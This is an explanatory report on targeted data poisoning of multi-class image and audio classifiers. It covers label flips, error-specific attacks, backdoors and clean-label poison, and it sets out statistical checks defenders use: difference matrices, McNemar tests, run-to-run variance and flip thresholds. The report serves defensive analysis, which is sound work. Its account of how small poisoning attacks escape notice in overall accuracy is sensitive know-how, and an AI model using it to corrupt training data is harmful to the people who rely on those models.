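# Engineered class confusions: which mix-ups targeted poisoning can cause in multi-class classifiers, and how to check for them

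## Classes, ambiguous labels and targeted poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. In a multi-class classifier, which sorts each input into one of several fixed classes, those errors can be very narrow. The model may mistake one class for another and handle everything else much as before. For example, a poisoned road-sign classifier might read stop signs as speed-limit signs and make no other unusual errors. Stop signs are then the *source class*, the true class whose inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and speed-limit signs are the *target class*, the wrong class the attacker wants it to predict. The source and target classes, in that order, form a *class pair*.

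Classifiers and people both confuse some classes with one another, even without an attacker. Those confusions may also be the easiest for an attacker to cause. Only experiments can show whether this is true, but it helps to know where the ordinary confusions come from.

### From scores to a predicted class

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one number, a score, for each class. A function called softmax converts the K scores z₁, …, z_K into positive shares that sum to one:

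p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The model predicts the class with the largest share. Suppose a photo gets scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The shares are about 60%, 37% and 3%, so the model predicts cat. Raising the dog score by slightly more than 0.5 would change the prediction to dog, but the truck score would have to rise by more than 3 to change it to truck.

Training sets these scores. For each example, the training procedure computes a penalty, usually −log p_y, where y is the label supplied with the example, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. Poisoning exploits the fact that this step doesn't check whether y is correct. Training on a photo of a dog labeled "cat" raises the cat score for that photo and, to some degree, for other photos that look like it.

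An unpoisoned classifier confuses some classes much more often than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes. The better network, with an accuracy of about 93%, correctly classified all 1,000 sandals in the test set and 983 of the 1,000 trousers. However, it misclassified 104 of the 1,000 shirts as T-shirts, 52 as pullovers and 38 as coats. The other network has a very different design and far fewer parameters, yet it misclassified 112 shirts as T-shirts. Since both networks often mistake shirts for T-shirts, the confusion probably comes mostly from the classes themselves. *DCNFIS* (2023), a paper on a more interpretable kind of classifier, points out that coats in this dataset differ from pullovers only by a vertical zipper or a line of buttons.

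Image classifiers often confuse cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photos in ten classes (six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle). *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) traces part of this confusion in one network to a single visual pattern, an edge between a black and an orange region, which occurs on both orange cats and orange dogs. Training the network further without the cat and dog photos that contained this edge reduced the confusion. This is a small but useful piece of evidence that the choice of training examples can change how often a network confuses one particular pair of classes. Not every frequent error is one that a person would make, though. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) lists cat→dog and dog→cat first among the most common errors of an image classifier, but the list also includes horse→bird, which the paper attributes to green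 backgrounds.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts test inputs by true class (rows) and predicted class (columns). The counts below come from *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) and cover the three most common classes in its main test. They exclude cases where the model predicted another vehicle type or gave no answer.

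| True class ↓ / Predicted class → | Passenger car | SUV | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 1,284 | 45 | 2 |
| SUV | 26 | 1,916 | 5 |
| Pickup | 2 | 12 | 200 |

The first row covers 1,331 passenger cars, of which the model called 1,284 passenger cars, 45 SUVs and 2 pickups. The middle column covers the 1,973 vehicles that the model called SUVs, of which 1,916 were SUVs, 45 were passenger cars and 12 were pickups. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts the errors for one pair of true and predicted classes.

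The direction of a confusion matters, since the model mistook 3.4% of the passenger cars for SUVs but only 1.3% of the SUVs for passenger cars. Class size matters too. The model mistook more passenger cars than pickups for SUVs because the test had far more passenger cars, but the error rate was higher for pickups (5.6% against 3.4%). For the same reason, a poisoning attack on a small class could greatly reduce accuracy on that class while hardly changing the model's overall accuracy. Class-level metrics are meant to reveal this kind of damage.

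### Ambiguity, mistakes and malicious flips

A label can look wrong because the input is ambiguous, because a labeller made a mistake, or because an attacker changed it. An input has *label ambiguity* when more than one class is plausible, so that competent labellers disagree. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset that is officially labelled 4, but for which an algorithm suggested 9 and five human reviewers reached no majority. The same paper shows a plain labelling mistake in CIFAR-10, an image labelled "cat" that a majority of the reviewers identified as a frog. In a malicious *label flip*, the attacker changes the label on, say, a clear photo of a dog to "cat" without altering the photo.

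In the data file, the mislabelled frog and the mislabelled dog both appear as clear pictures with wrong labels. An attacker chooses which examples to flip, how many, and to which label, but the resulting pattern may not reveal the attack, because honest mistakes also cluster. Northcutt and colleagues remark that a tiger in ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player", and their human checks confirmed that most of the errors they found were systematic. Many wrong labels in one class pair are therefore not proof of an attack, especially when the two classes resemble each other.

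Measuring ambiguity takes many opinions per image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 online workers classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, collecting 511,400 judgments, or about 50 per image. They also included obvious images as attention checks and dropped the 14 workers who did badly on them, so carelessness should explain little of the disagreement. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each image a distribution over the ten classes. If an image gets 30 votes for cat and 20 for dog, the distribution shows an ambiguity that the single label "cat" would not.

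Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that classifiers should learn the full distribution of human labels, because disagreement reflects real ambiguity rather than noise around one true answer. They compared training on single labels with training on full distributions, using 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover the whole range from agreement to disagreement. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.35 with single labels and 0.49 with full distributions, neither of which is high. A model can be confident about images that people disagree on and uncertain about images that they agree on, so anyone testing whether ambiguous class pairs are easier to poison has to specify whether they mean ambiguous to people or to the model.

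Whether a label counts as wrong or ambiguous also depends on the criterion. Northcutt and colleagues counted a CIFAR-10 test label as an error if fewer than three of five reviewers supported it. They found 54 errors among 10,000 images, but the reviewers had no majority view on 32 of these, and only 18 had a clear correction. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, instead used the CIFAR-10H votes, called a label wrong when the most common vote was for another class, and found that 0.8% of labels were wrong. For ImageNet's validation images, estimates of the label error rate range from about 6% (Northcutt and colleagues) to 11.1% or 15.7% (Guo, under two human relabellings), and a further 30% of the images show several labelled objects.

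These errors are in the data people use to evaluate models, so some of the mistakes counted against the model in a confusion matrix are labelling mistakes. Guo found that about 61% of the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got "wrong" were mislabelled.

### Why more than two classes give the attacker a choice

A spam filter has two classes, so it can misclassify spam only as "not spam", and an attacker who wants errors on spam has nothing further to decide. With K classes, each input has K−1 possible wrong answers. This gives K(K−1) ordered pairs of correct and wrong classes, which is 90 for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet.

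Even in label flipping, the simplest attack, an attacker can choose which wrong label to use if there are more than two classes. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), gives the flip as y → 1 − y for two classes and as a random pick from the labels other than y for more classes. Suppose an attacker flips 9% of the dog labels in a ten-class dataset. Random picks give each of the nine wrong classes about 1% of the dogs, while always picking "cat" puts the whole 9% into one class with the same number of flips. In a *flip matrix*, entry (i, j) is the share of class-i training examples that carry label j. Always picking "cat" makes the entry for dog and cat about nine times as large as random picks do. Whether 9% is enough to change predictions depends on thresholds that come from probability theory.

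*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) extended poisoning from two-class to multi-class problems. It introduced the terms *error-generic*, for attacks where any wrong class will do, and *error-specific*, for attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. The paper treats this distinction as separate from an older one between attacks on a chosen set of inputs and indiscriminate attacks on all of them.

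The attacker picks a set of poison examples P, and the victim trains on the clean data plus P, which yields parameters w(P). In an error-generic attack, the attacker looks for the P that maximizes the loss L(V, w(P)), where L is the average penalty and V is a set of clean validation examples. In an error-specific attack, the attacker first changes the labels in V to the answers they want, then looks for the P that minimizes the loss on this relabelled set. Examples the attacker wants classified correctly keep their true labels. Solving either problem takes a lot of computation because each candidate P requires a new training run. The paper's technical contribution is a less computationally demanding way to trace the effect of each poison example back through the training steps.

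They tested both attacks on MNIST with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and 1,000 training images. Adding up to 60 error-generic poison examples, less than 6% of the data, almost doubled the error rate. Errors increased across all ten digits, although some digits, such as 5, were easier to poison. In the error-specific attack, they aimed to get 8s classified as 3s. They started from copies of 3s and 8s with swapped labels and adjusted the pixels. With less than 4% poison, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were labeled as 3s. The only other digit with a higher error rate was 3, and that increase was slight.

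In this experiment, then, an attacker could cause a single confusion and leave most of the confusion matrix unchanged. But the model was already weak, and 8 and 3 are probably an easy pair to confuse. The same method had little effect on a convolutional network, the standard type of image model at the time. Ten poison examples among 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 barely raised its error, while logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3%.

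### What an attacker may want

Crossing the two distinctions, which inputs and which wrong class, gives most of the aims in the literature. The examples use CIFAR-10's classes.

| Aim | Example | Inputs affected | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy everywhere | More errors of every kind | All | Any |
| Draw everything into one class | Ships, frogs and cats all become "truck" | All | One |
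| Ruin one class | Dogs become anything but "dog" | One class | Any |
| Turn one class into another | Dogs become "cat" | One class | One |
| Misclassify one chosen input | One particular photo of a dog becomes "cat" | One input | Usually one |
| Plant a backdoor | Any photo with a small yellow square becomes "cat" | Inputs with the trigger | Usually one |

The fourth row is engineered class confusion in the strict sense. The fifth can be narrower than a single photo suggests. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system recognizes one particular digit spoken by one particular person. Attacks on a subpopulation, such as black dogs, fall between the fourth and fifth rows.

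In a *backdoor* attack, unlike the others, the attacker must also act after training, by putting the trigger pattern into an input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a confusion matrix from ordinary test data shows no sign of the attack.

Papers use these terms differently. Goldblum and colleagues, like many others, use "target" for the input under attack and "base class" for what this report calls the target class. Zhao and colleagues use "targeted" only for attacks on specific samples and count backdoors separately.

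### What an attacker may control

The weakest attacker commonly assumed can only change labels, as a careless or dishonest labelling contractor could. Other attackers supply the content but don't control the labels, as when a company collects photos from the web and has its own staff annotate them. These attackers need a *clean-label poison*, an example whose content has been subtly altered while its label still looks right. To get one photo of a dog misread as a cat, the attacker might publish photos of cats with faint changes that make the network represent them much like that dog. A reviewer would still see cats labelled "cat". Attackers who control both content and labels have the most freedom, and most backdoor attacks assume this level of control. An attacker who knows the model's architecture and training data can calculate effective poison, while one who knows neither has to develop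 it on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

In *federated learning*, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data, so an attacker can also control a share of the participants. A central server sends out the current model. Each participant trains it on its own data and sends back the changes to the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates, typically by averaging them, and starts the next round with the new model. If 5 of 100 equal participants label all their dogs as cats, and everyone has about the same number of dogs, then 5% of all dog labels are wrong, much as if someone had flipped them in a single dataset.

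Goldblum and colleagues describe such an attacker as both strong and weak. A malicious participant has complete control over its own examples, its labels and the update it sends, so it can tamper with the update directly instead of training honestly on its flipped data. But it sees only a small part of the training data and does not know what the other participants hold. Privacy protections may help the attacker. Under *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that masks each update before it leaves the participant, the server receives only the combined result in readable form and cannot screen individual updates for tampering.

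## How to measure an engineered confusion

Whichever route an attacker takes, the damage ends up in the trained model's predictions, so a defender can look for it by testing the model. The defender needs a *trusted test set*, which is labelled data kept out of the attacker's reach and used only for checking models. They usually also need a reference model, trained the same way on data they trust, because without one it is hard to tell an engineered confusion from a natural one.

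### From counts to rates

Let N_ij be the number of test inputs of class i that the model predicts as class j, and let n_i be the total number of test inputs of class i. Dividing each row of the confusion matrix by its total gives the *row-normalised* confusion matrix R:

R_ij = N_ij / n_i

The diagonal entry R_ii is the *class recall*, the share of class i that the model gets right. For a source class s and a target class t, the entry R_st is the *pair confusion rate*, the share of source-class inputs that the model predicts as the target class. *Precision* works down a column instead. It is the share of the inputs predicted as class j that really belong to class j:

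P_j = N_jj / (N_1j + … + N_Kj)

In the vehicle counts given earlier, the recall for pickups is 200/214, or 93.5%, and the pair confusion rate for pickup→SUV is 12/214, or 5.6%. If an attack makes the model mistake 50 more pickups for SUVs, pickup recall falls to 70.1% and the pair confusion rate rises to 29.0%, but SUV precision only falls from 97.1% to 94.7%, because the test set has nine times as many SUVs as pickups. Unlike recall and pair confusion rates, precision depends on the mix of classes in the test set, so the rows are a better place to look for an attack than the columns.

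The *difference matrix* subtracts the reference model's rates from the suspect model's:

D_ij = R_ij(suspect) − R_ij(reference)

Every row of R sums to one, so every row of D sums to zero. In the pickup example, D has +23.4 points at (pickup, SUV), −23.4 points at (pickup, pickup) and zeros elsewhere. This is a perfectly clean engineered confusion because one class loses recall and the lost share of its predictions all goes to a single wrong class.

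### Rates in the attack literature

Papers on attacks use their own names for these quantities. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) defines change-to-target and change-from-target rates, and calls the target class the "supplanter" and the source class the "victim". *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis* (Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma, 2022) defines the other three rates in the table below.

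| Rate | Entries of R it reads | Subtracts the clean model's value? |
|---|---|---|
| Change-to-target | (k, t) for each class k except the target, and their average weighted by class size | Yes |
| Change-from-target | (k, k) for each class k | Yes |
| Target-specified adversary task accuracy | (s, t) | No |
| Maximum adversary task accuracy | (s, c) for whichever wrong class c gives the highest rate | No |
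| Main task accuracy | All diagonal entries except (s, s), averaged by class size | No |

The printed formula for the change-from-target rate gives values with the opposite sign to those in Zhao and Lao's tables. The formula takes the share of correct predictions after poisoning minus the share before, which equals D_kk, so a class that loses recall should get a negative value. But their CIFAR-10 results list +51.14% for trucks, the class under attack, and −7.07% for airplanes, and their text explains that negative values mean improved accuracy. The tables must therefore use before minus after. "Recall loss" is a less confusing name for recall before minus recall after.

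Some of the paper's change-to-target figures are probably plain shares of predictions, including correct predictions of the target class. The formula gives an unpoisoned model a score of zero, since nothing has changed, yet the paper describes one CIFAR-10 attack as raising the rate from 10% to about 60%. Ten per cent is roughly the share of all predictions that each of ten equally common classes receives.

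Recall loss alone doesn't show which classes the model assigned the misclassified inputs to. The attack on trucks used "airplane" as the wrong label, but the truck recall loss of 51.14 points would look the same if the model had classified those trucks as ships. A loss for one class also doesn't show that the attack was specific to it. When Zhao and Lao simply relabelled images from all classes as airplanes, trucks lost 18.42 points but deer lost 32.65. As a side effect, poisoning can also raise one class's recall while lowering its precision. The 7-point gain for airplanes fits this, because a model that has learned to predict "airplane" more often will get more real airplanes right.

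Target-specified adversary task accuracy is the pair confusion rate of the poisoned model. It includes any confusion that existed before poisoning, so the unpoisoned vehicle classifier would score 5.6% for pickup→SUV. Sun and colleagues also report the highest scores within 50 rounds of training, not the final scores. Their main task accuracy excludes the source class, so it can stay near 99% while accuracy on the source class collapses. In one of their MNIST simulations, the poisoned model classified 96.8% of the source digits as the target digit, and main task accuracy was 98.9%.

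The maximum version suits an attacker who wants the source class misclassified and doesn't care which class it is mistaken for. It takes the best result over separate attacks, one for each possible target class. As printed, the maximum includes the source class itself, which has to be left out because otherwise a healthy model would score its recall on that class. A defender with a single suspect model can use a similar number, the largest off-diagonal entry in the source row, though it is better to subtract the reference model's rates first.

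### Why overall accuracy hides the attack

Overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by each class's share β_i of the test data:

accuracy = β_1 R_11 + … + β_K R_KK

If an attack changes the recall of only one class s, accuracy changes by β_s times the change in R_ss. Recall can't fall below zero, so accuracy can't fall by more than β_s times the class's recall before the attack, which is at most β_s. On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao lowered one class's recall by 62 points. With 1,000 classes of equal size, that lowers overall accuracy by 0.062 points. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the attack adds 31 errors among 50,000 images.

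A drop that small can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between training runs. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the same ImageNet network five times on the same data and got an average accuracy of 76.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states the same bound and gives an example with a rare class. The data are about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions, of which 84% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the classifier mistook 95.7% of the test trucks for cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both with and without the relabelling.

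Dahme defines β as the class's share of the training data, but the bound should use its share of the test data, because accuracy is computed on test data. The two shares are about the same in this example, but a test set with equal numbers of all six vehicle types would raise the bound for trucks from under 3 points to almost 17. The reported accuracy is also a little higher than expected. If the clean model had classified most trucks correctly, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy didn't change. Either gains in other classes made up for the loss, or the clean model already misclassified most trucks, perhaps as buses. The second is quite possible, because a model that always predicted "car" would be right about 84% of the time. The clean model's truck recall would show which explanation is right, but Dahme doesn't report it.

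### How many test images it takes

Class-level and pair-level rates avoid the masking problem, but each is computed from far fewer images than overall accuracy, and there are many more of them to check. Suppose a classifier has ten classes with 1,000 test images each and a recall of 90% in every class. If the reference model mistakes 10 of the 1,000 dogs for cats and the suspect model mistakes 30, the increase could be due to an attack or to chance.

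The textbook test for two proportions divides the difference in rates by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.03, their average p is 0.02 and n is 1,000, so z is 0.02/0.00626, or about 3.19. If the defender had already suspected dog→cat, this would be strong evidence, since chance alone gives a value at least this far from zero only about 0.14% of the time. But a defender who doesn't know which pair to suspect has to check all 90, and some of those will give large values by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the defender tests each pair at 0.05/90, or 0.056%, which requires a z of about 3.45. Testing only for increases lowers the threshold to about 3.26, but the z for the tripled error rate is below both thresholds.

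With 2,000 images per class and the same error rates, z grows by a factor of √2 to about 4.5, which easily passes the test. But z varies from one sample of images to the next, so the test would catch this confusion about 40% of the time with 1,000 images per class and about 86% of the time with 2,000.

Coarser checks do much worse on the same 20 extra errors, even though they need less correction for multiple checks:

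| Check | Errors, reference → suspect | z | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog→cat rate (one of 90 pairs) | 10 → 30 of 1,000 | 3.19 | 3.45 |
| Dog recall (one of 10 classes) | 100 → 120 of 1,000 | 1.43 | 2.81 |
| Overall accuracy | 1,000 → 1,020 of 10,000 | 0.47 | 1.96 |

The 20 extra errors stand out in the pair-level check because the entry starts at a low rate. When an attack spreads its errors over many wrong classes, recall shows the change more clearly than any single pair does. If the number of dogs misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes rose from 10 to 20, the z for each pair would be only about 1.8, but the z for dog recall would be about 5.9.

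ImageNet has 999,000 class pairs, which raises the threshold to about 5.45. With 50 test images per class, a pair that started with no errors would need about 23 errors, nearly half the class's images, to pass that threshold, though the formula is only a rough guide for counts this small. A defender with that many classes needs far more test images or a short list of pairs chosen in advance.

### Testing both models on the same images

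The two-proportion test assumes that each model was tested on its own set of images. Usually both models classify the same test set, which breaks the assumption that the two error rates are independent. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) raised this objection when the test was widely used and recommended McNemar's test instead, at least when researchers can train only once. McNemar's test counts only the images on which the two models disagree.

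Applied to a single class pair, it works as follows. For every dog in the test set, record whether each model predicts "cat". Let b be the number of dogs that only the suspect model calls a cat, and c the number that only the reference model does. If the models were equally prone to this error, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The usual test statistic is

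χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Computing the coin-toss probability directly is safer for small counts. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) does this when b + c is below 25. In the running example, b − c is always 20, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the reference model's 10 errors the suspect model repeats. The last column gives the exact coin-toss probability, which must be below 0.00056 to pass the correction for 90 pairs.

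| Errors repeated | b | c | Probability under chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 images, the paired test detects what the unpaired test missed if the suspect model repeats at least half of the old errors, but pairing doesn't help if it repeats none. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) likewise points out that when comparing accuracies, a test's *power* (its chance of detecting a real difference) depends on how often the two models agree, as well as on the size of the test set and of the difference. Pairing should usually help, because models trained on mostly the same data tend to share many of their errors, since some images are hard.

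### Variation between training runs

A significant McNemar result shows that two particular models differ, but not that poisoning caused the difference, since two models trained on identical clean data also differ. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can vary too. Dietterich warns that McNemar's test doesn't measure this randomness or the effect of drawing a different training set.

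*Churn* is the share of test inputs on which two models disagree. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports churn of 5.5% to 24.9% between identically configured runs, depending on the setting. McNemar's test remains valid despite churn if randomness in training affects each image separately, because each disagreement between two clean runs is then a fair coin toss, as the test assumes. The test becomes unreliable when errors are correlated. For example, one run may happen to place the boundary between cats and dogs a little closer to the dogs, so that dozens of dogs are misclassified as cats at once.

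Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, offers the best evidence that errors mostly don't move together. He trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing nothing but the random seed. For the longest training, errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If ε_i is the share of runs that misclassify image i, independence also predicts the variance of the error rate on n test images:

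variance = (1/n²) × [ε_1(1 − ε_1) + … + ε_n(1 − ε_n)]

This gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

The same reasoning limits how much a single entry of the confusion matrix can vary between clean runs. Let q_i be the share of clean runs that classify dog image i as a cat. The number of dogs classified as cats then has a standard deviation of √[q_1(1 − q_1) + … + q_n(1 − q_n)]. If this number averages 10 out of 1,000, the standard deviation is zero when the same 10 dogs are misclassified in every run, and it reaches its maximum of about 3.1 when all 1,000 dogs have an equal 1% risk. A suspect model with 30 such errors would be more than six standard deviations above the clean average. Retraining the reference model many times can therefore guard against false alarms and also give a much sharper test than comparing two single models.

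However, the limit only holds if errors are independent, and Jordan found exceptions. When he trained for 4 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 64, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the actual figure was 0.56. Models also varied more than the formula predicted when fine-tuning of a large language model was unstable, and when the test images differed in kind from the training images. He also studied errors in general, not entries for particular class pairs, where a small shared shift would matter more.

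Evidence on individual classes is more worrying but harder to interpret. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten copies of a network on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The least stable class's accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, or 4 times that of overall accuracy, and almost 6 points on CIFAR-100, or 23 times. Averaging explains part of the difference. If K classes of equal size vary independently and equally, each has √K times the standard deviation of their average, or about 3.2 times for ten classes and 10 times for a hundred. The ratio can also be higher because some classes are harder than others and because ten runs give only a rough estimate of spread. The CIFAR-10 ratio is therefore about what one would expect, but the CIFAR-100 ratio may or may not be a sign of whole classes shifting.

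*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2021) reports a more extreme case. With everything else identical, software and hardware effects made the accuracy on one class differ by up to 52.4 points between runs, while overall accuracy differed by at most 2.9 points. The 52.4-point difference is the worst case across six networks and three datasets, so it is weak evidence about typical models, but it is about as large as the truck recall loss that Zhao and Lao caused on purpose.

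Even if training were fully repeatable, a clean and a poisoned model trained from the same seed would still differ partly by chance. Removing or correcting even a few training examples changes the calculations, and small changes grow. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that altering a single bit of the starting parameters can produce as much disagreement between two networks as all the usual random factors together, although he found that this depends on how long training lasts. Making training repeatable also takes more GPU time, up to 746% of normal in the worst case that Zhuang and colleagues measured.

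Training several reference models on clean data before judging the suspect gives a mean and standard deviation for every entry in the confusion matrix. An increase of 20 in the dog→cat count is alarming if the standard deviation between clean runs is about 3, but unremarkable if it is 10. Ten runs are enough to estimate each standard deviation to within about a quarter of its value, but too few to test only whether the suspect's count exceeds that of every clean run. With m clean runs, an unpoisoned model would do so by chance with probability 1/(m + 1) for each pair, so passing the multiple-comparison correction for 90 pairs would take 1,799 clean runs.

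### When the test labels are doubtful

All these rates are accurate only if the test labels are right. Guo estimates that 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, or an average of 8 images per class, each counted in the wrong row. If most of a class's mislabelled images belong to one other class, they could account for most of a baseline of 10 errors.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes label noise with a table T, in which T_ij is the probability that an input of class i carries label j. This is a flip matrix for the test set. If π_ik is the share of images labelled i that really belong to class k, which follows from T and the class sizes, the measured rate is a mixture of the true ones:

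measured R_ij = π_i1 R_1j + … + π_iK R_Kj

Suppose 2% of the images labelled "dog" are really cats, and the model classifies 90% of cats and 5% of real dogs as "cat". The measured dog→cat rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90%, or 6.7%. If an attack raises the true rate to 25%, the measured rate rises to 26.3%, an increase of 19.6 points compared with a true increase of 20. Label errors can therefore noticeably distort a single confusion matrix but barely change the difference matrix, provided that both models classify the mislabelled images alike.

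The formula assumes that, within a class, mislabelled images are no harder to classify than others. This is unlikely to hold for ambiguous images. Training runs also differ most on these images, because q(1 − q) is largest when half the runs classify an image as a cat and half as a dog. A few dozen ambiguous images can therefore account for much of the random variation in an entry, as well as many of its apparent errors.

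These measurements don't help if the attacker can also change the test labels. If a dishonest contractor labels both the training and the test data, some dogs will carry the label "cat" in both. When the poisoned model calls those test dogs cats, its answers match the labels and count as correct predictions in the cat row.

Genuinely ambiguous images are easier to handle if each test image has several labels, as in CIFAR-10H. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes two images from that dataset, a cat that most people recognised but many didn't, and a "deer" on which the annotators did not agree at all. A model that calls the second image a horse has hardly made a mistake, but an ordinary confusion matrix counts this error as much as calling an obvious deer a truck.

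There are two simple ways to use the extra labels. One is to divide each image among the rows in proportion to its votes. If an image has 30 votes for cat and 20 for dog and the model predicts "dog", the image adds 0.6 to the cat→dog entry and 0.4 to the dog→dog entry. The other is to compute the matrix separately for clear and ambiguous images. The second is better for finding attacks, because ambiguity can't explain a new confusion among clear images and McNemar's test needs whole images. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts rated how probable the given class was for a sample of objects. The clear cases, where the crowd's vote share was expected to be at least 0.75, typically got expert ratings of 0.75 to 0.85, and the ambiguous ones got 0.4 to 0.5. Crowd votes therefore seem good enough to separate the two groups. The original labels should stay in the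 file next to the votes and the new majority label, as in the handwritten digit dataset described in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), so that others can check how much a result depends on the choice of labels.

The number of labels needed per image depends on their use. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated between 2 and 18 annotators and found that agreement scores improved little beyond about six to eight. That many may be enough to choose a majority label, but it is too few to measure ambiguity. For an image that splits people evenly, the vote share has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with 8 votes and 7 with 50. Significance tests can require even more labels. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the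 best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

Fifty labels for every test image would be too expensive for most projects, but a defender can collect them only for the images where they could change the verdict. In the dog→cat example, the two models disagree about at most 40 dogs, so fifty labels for each would take at most 2,000 judgments, compared with more than half a million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The annotators should label all of these dogs without knowing which model made which prediction, because rechecking only the suspect model's errors would bias the comparison in its favour.

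## What probability theory says about flipped labels

Probability theory lets us predict some of the damage from label flips before training, whereas a confusion matrix shows it only afterwards. If we know how ambiguous an input is and what share of labels the attacker flips, we can work out which class a learner with unlimited data would choose.

### The threshold for one-way flips

Let η_i(x) be the probability that input x belongs to class i. For a clear photo of a dog, η_dog is close to 1. For a photo that 30 of 50 people call a cat and 20 call a dog, η_cat might be 0.6 and η_dog 0.4. Let T be the flip matrix, with true classes as rows and supplied labels as columns. If the attacker picks examples at random within each class, inputs like x carry label j with probability

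η̃_j(x) = η_1(x)T_1j + … + η_K(x)T_Kj

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, start their theory from the same relation. A learner that sees only the supplied labels can estimate η̃ but not η. The "ideal learner" predicts the class with the largest η̃, which gives the fewest errors on the supplied labels but not necessarily on the true ones.

Now suppose the attacker changes a share ρ of the source-class labels s to the target class t and leaves everything else alone. Then

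η̃_s = (1 − ρ)η_s and η̃_t = η_t + ρη_s

so the target class beats the source class when

η_t/η_s > 1 − 2ρ

The 2 appears because each flip removes an example of s and adds one of t. If an attacker can only add mislabelled examples, each one has half the effect of a flip. When a is the number of mislabelled examples added per clean source example, the condition becomes η_t/η_s > 1 − a. Flipping 20% of the source labels therefore has the same effect on the choice between s and t as adding mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean source examples.

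For a clear source input, η_t is zero and the attacker has to flip more than half of the source-class labels. Ambiguous inputs require fewer flips. If s and t are the only plausible classes, t becomes the most probable label when η_t exceeds (1 − 2ρ)/(2 − 2ρ), which is 0.474 for ρ = 0.05, 0.375 for ρ = 0.2 and about 0.167 for ρ = 0.4. For the photo with 30 votes for cat and 20 for dog, the most probable label changes to dog once the attacker has flipped more than a sixth of the cat labels.

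Until ρ reaches one half, flipped labels therefore change an ideal learner's predictions only for inputs that are naturally ambiguous between the two classes. If no cat looks at all like a dog, flipping 49% of the cat labels to "dog" changes no predictions, and flipping 51% changes the prediction for every cat. If many cats look somewhat like dogs, the pair confusion rate starts to rise at a much lower ρ.

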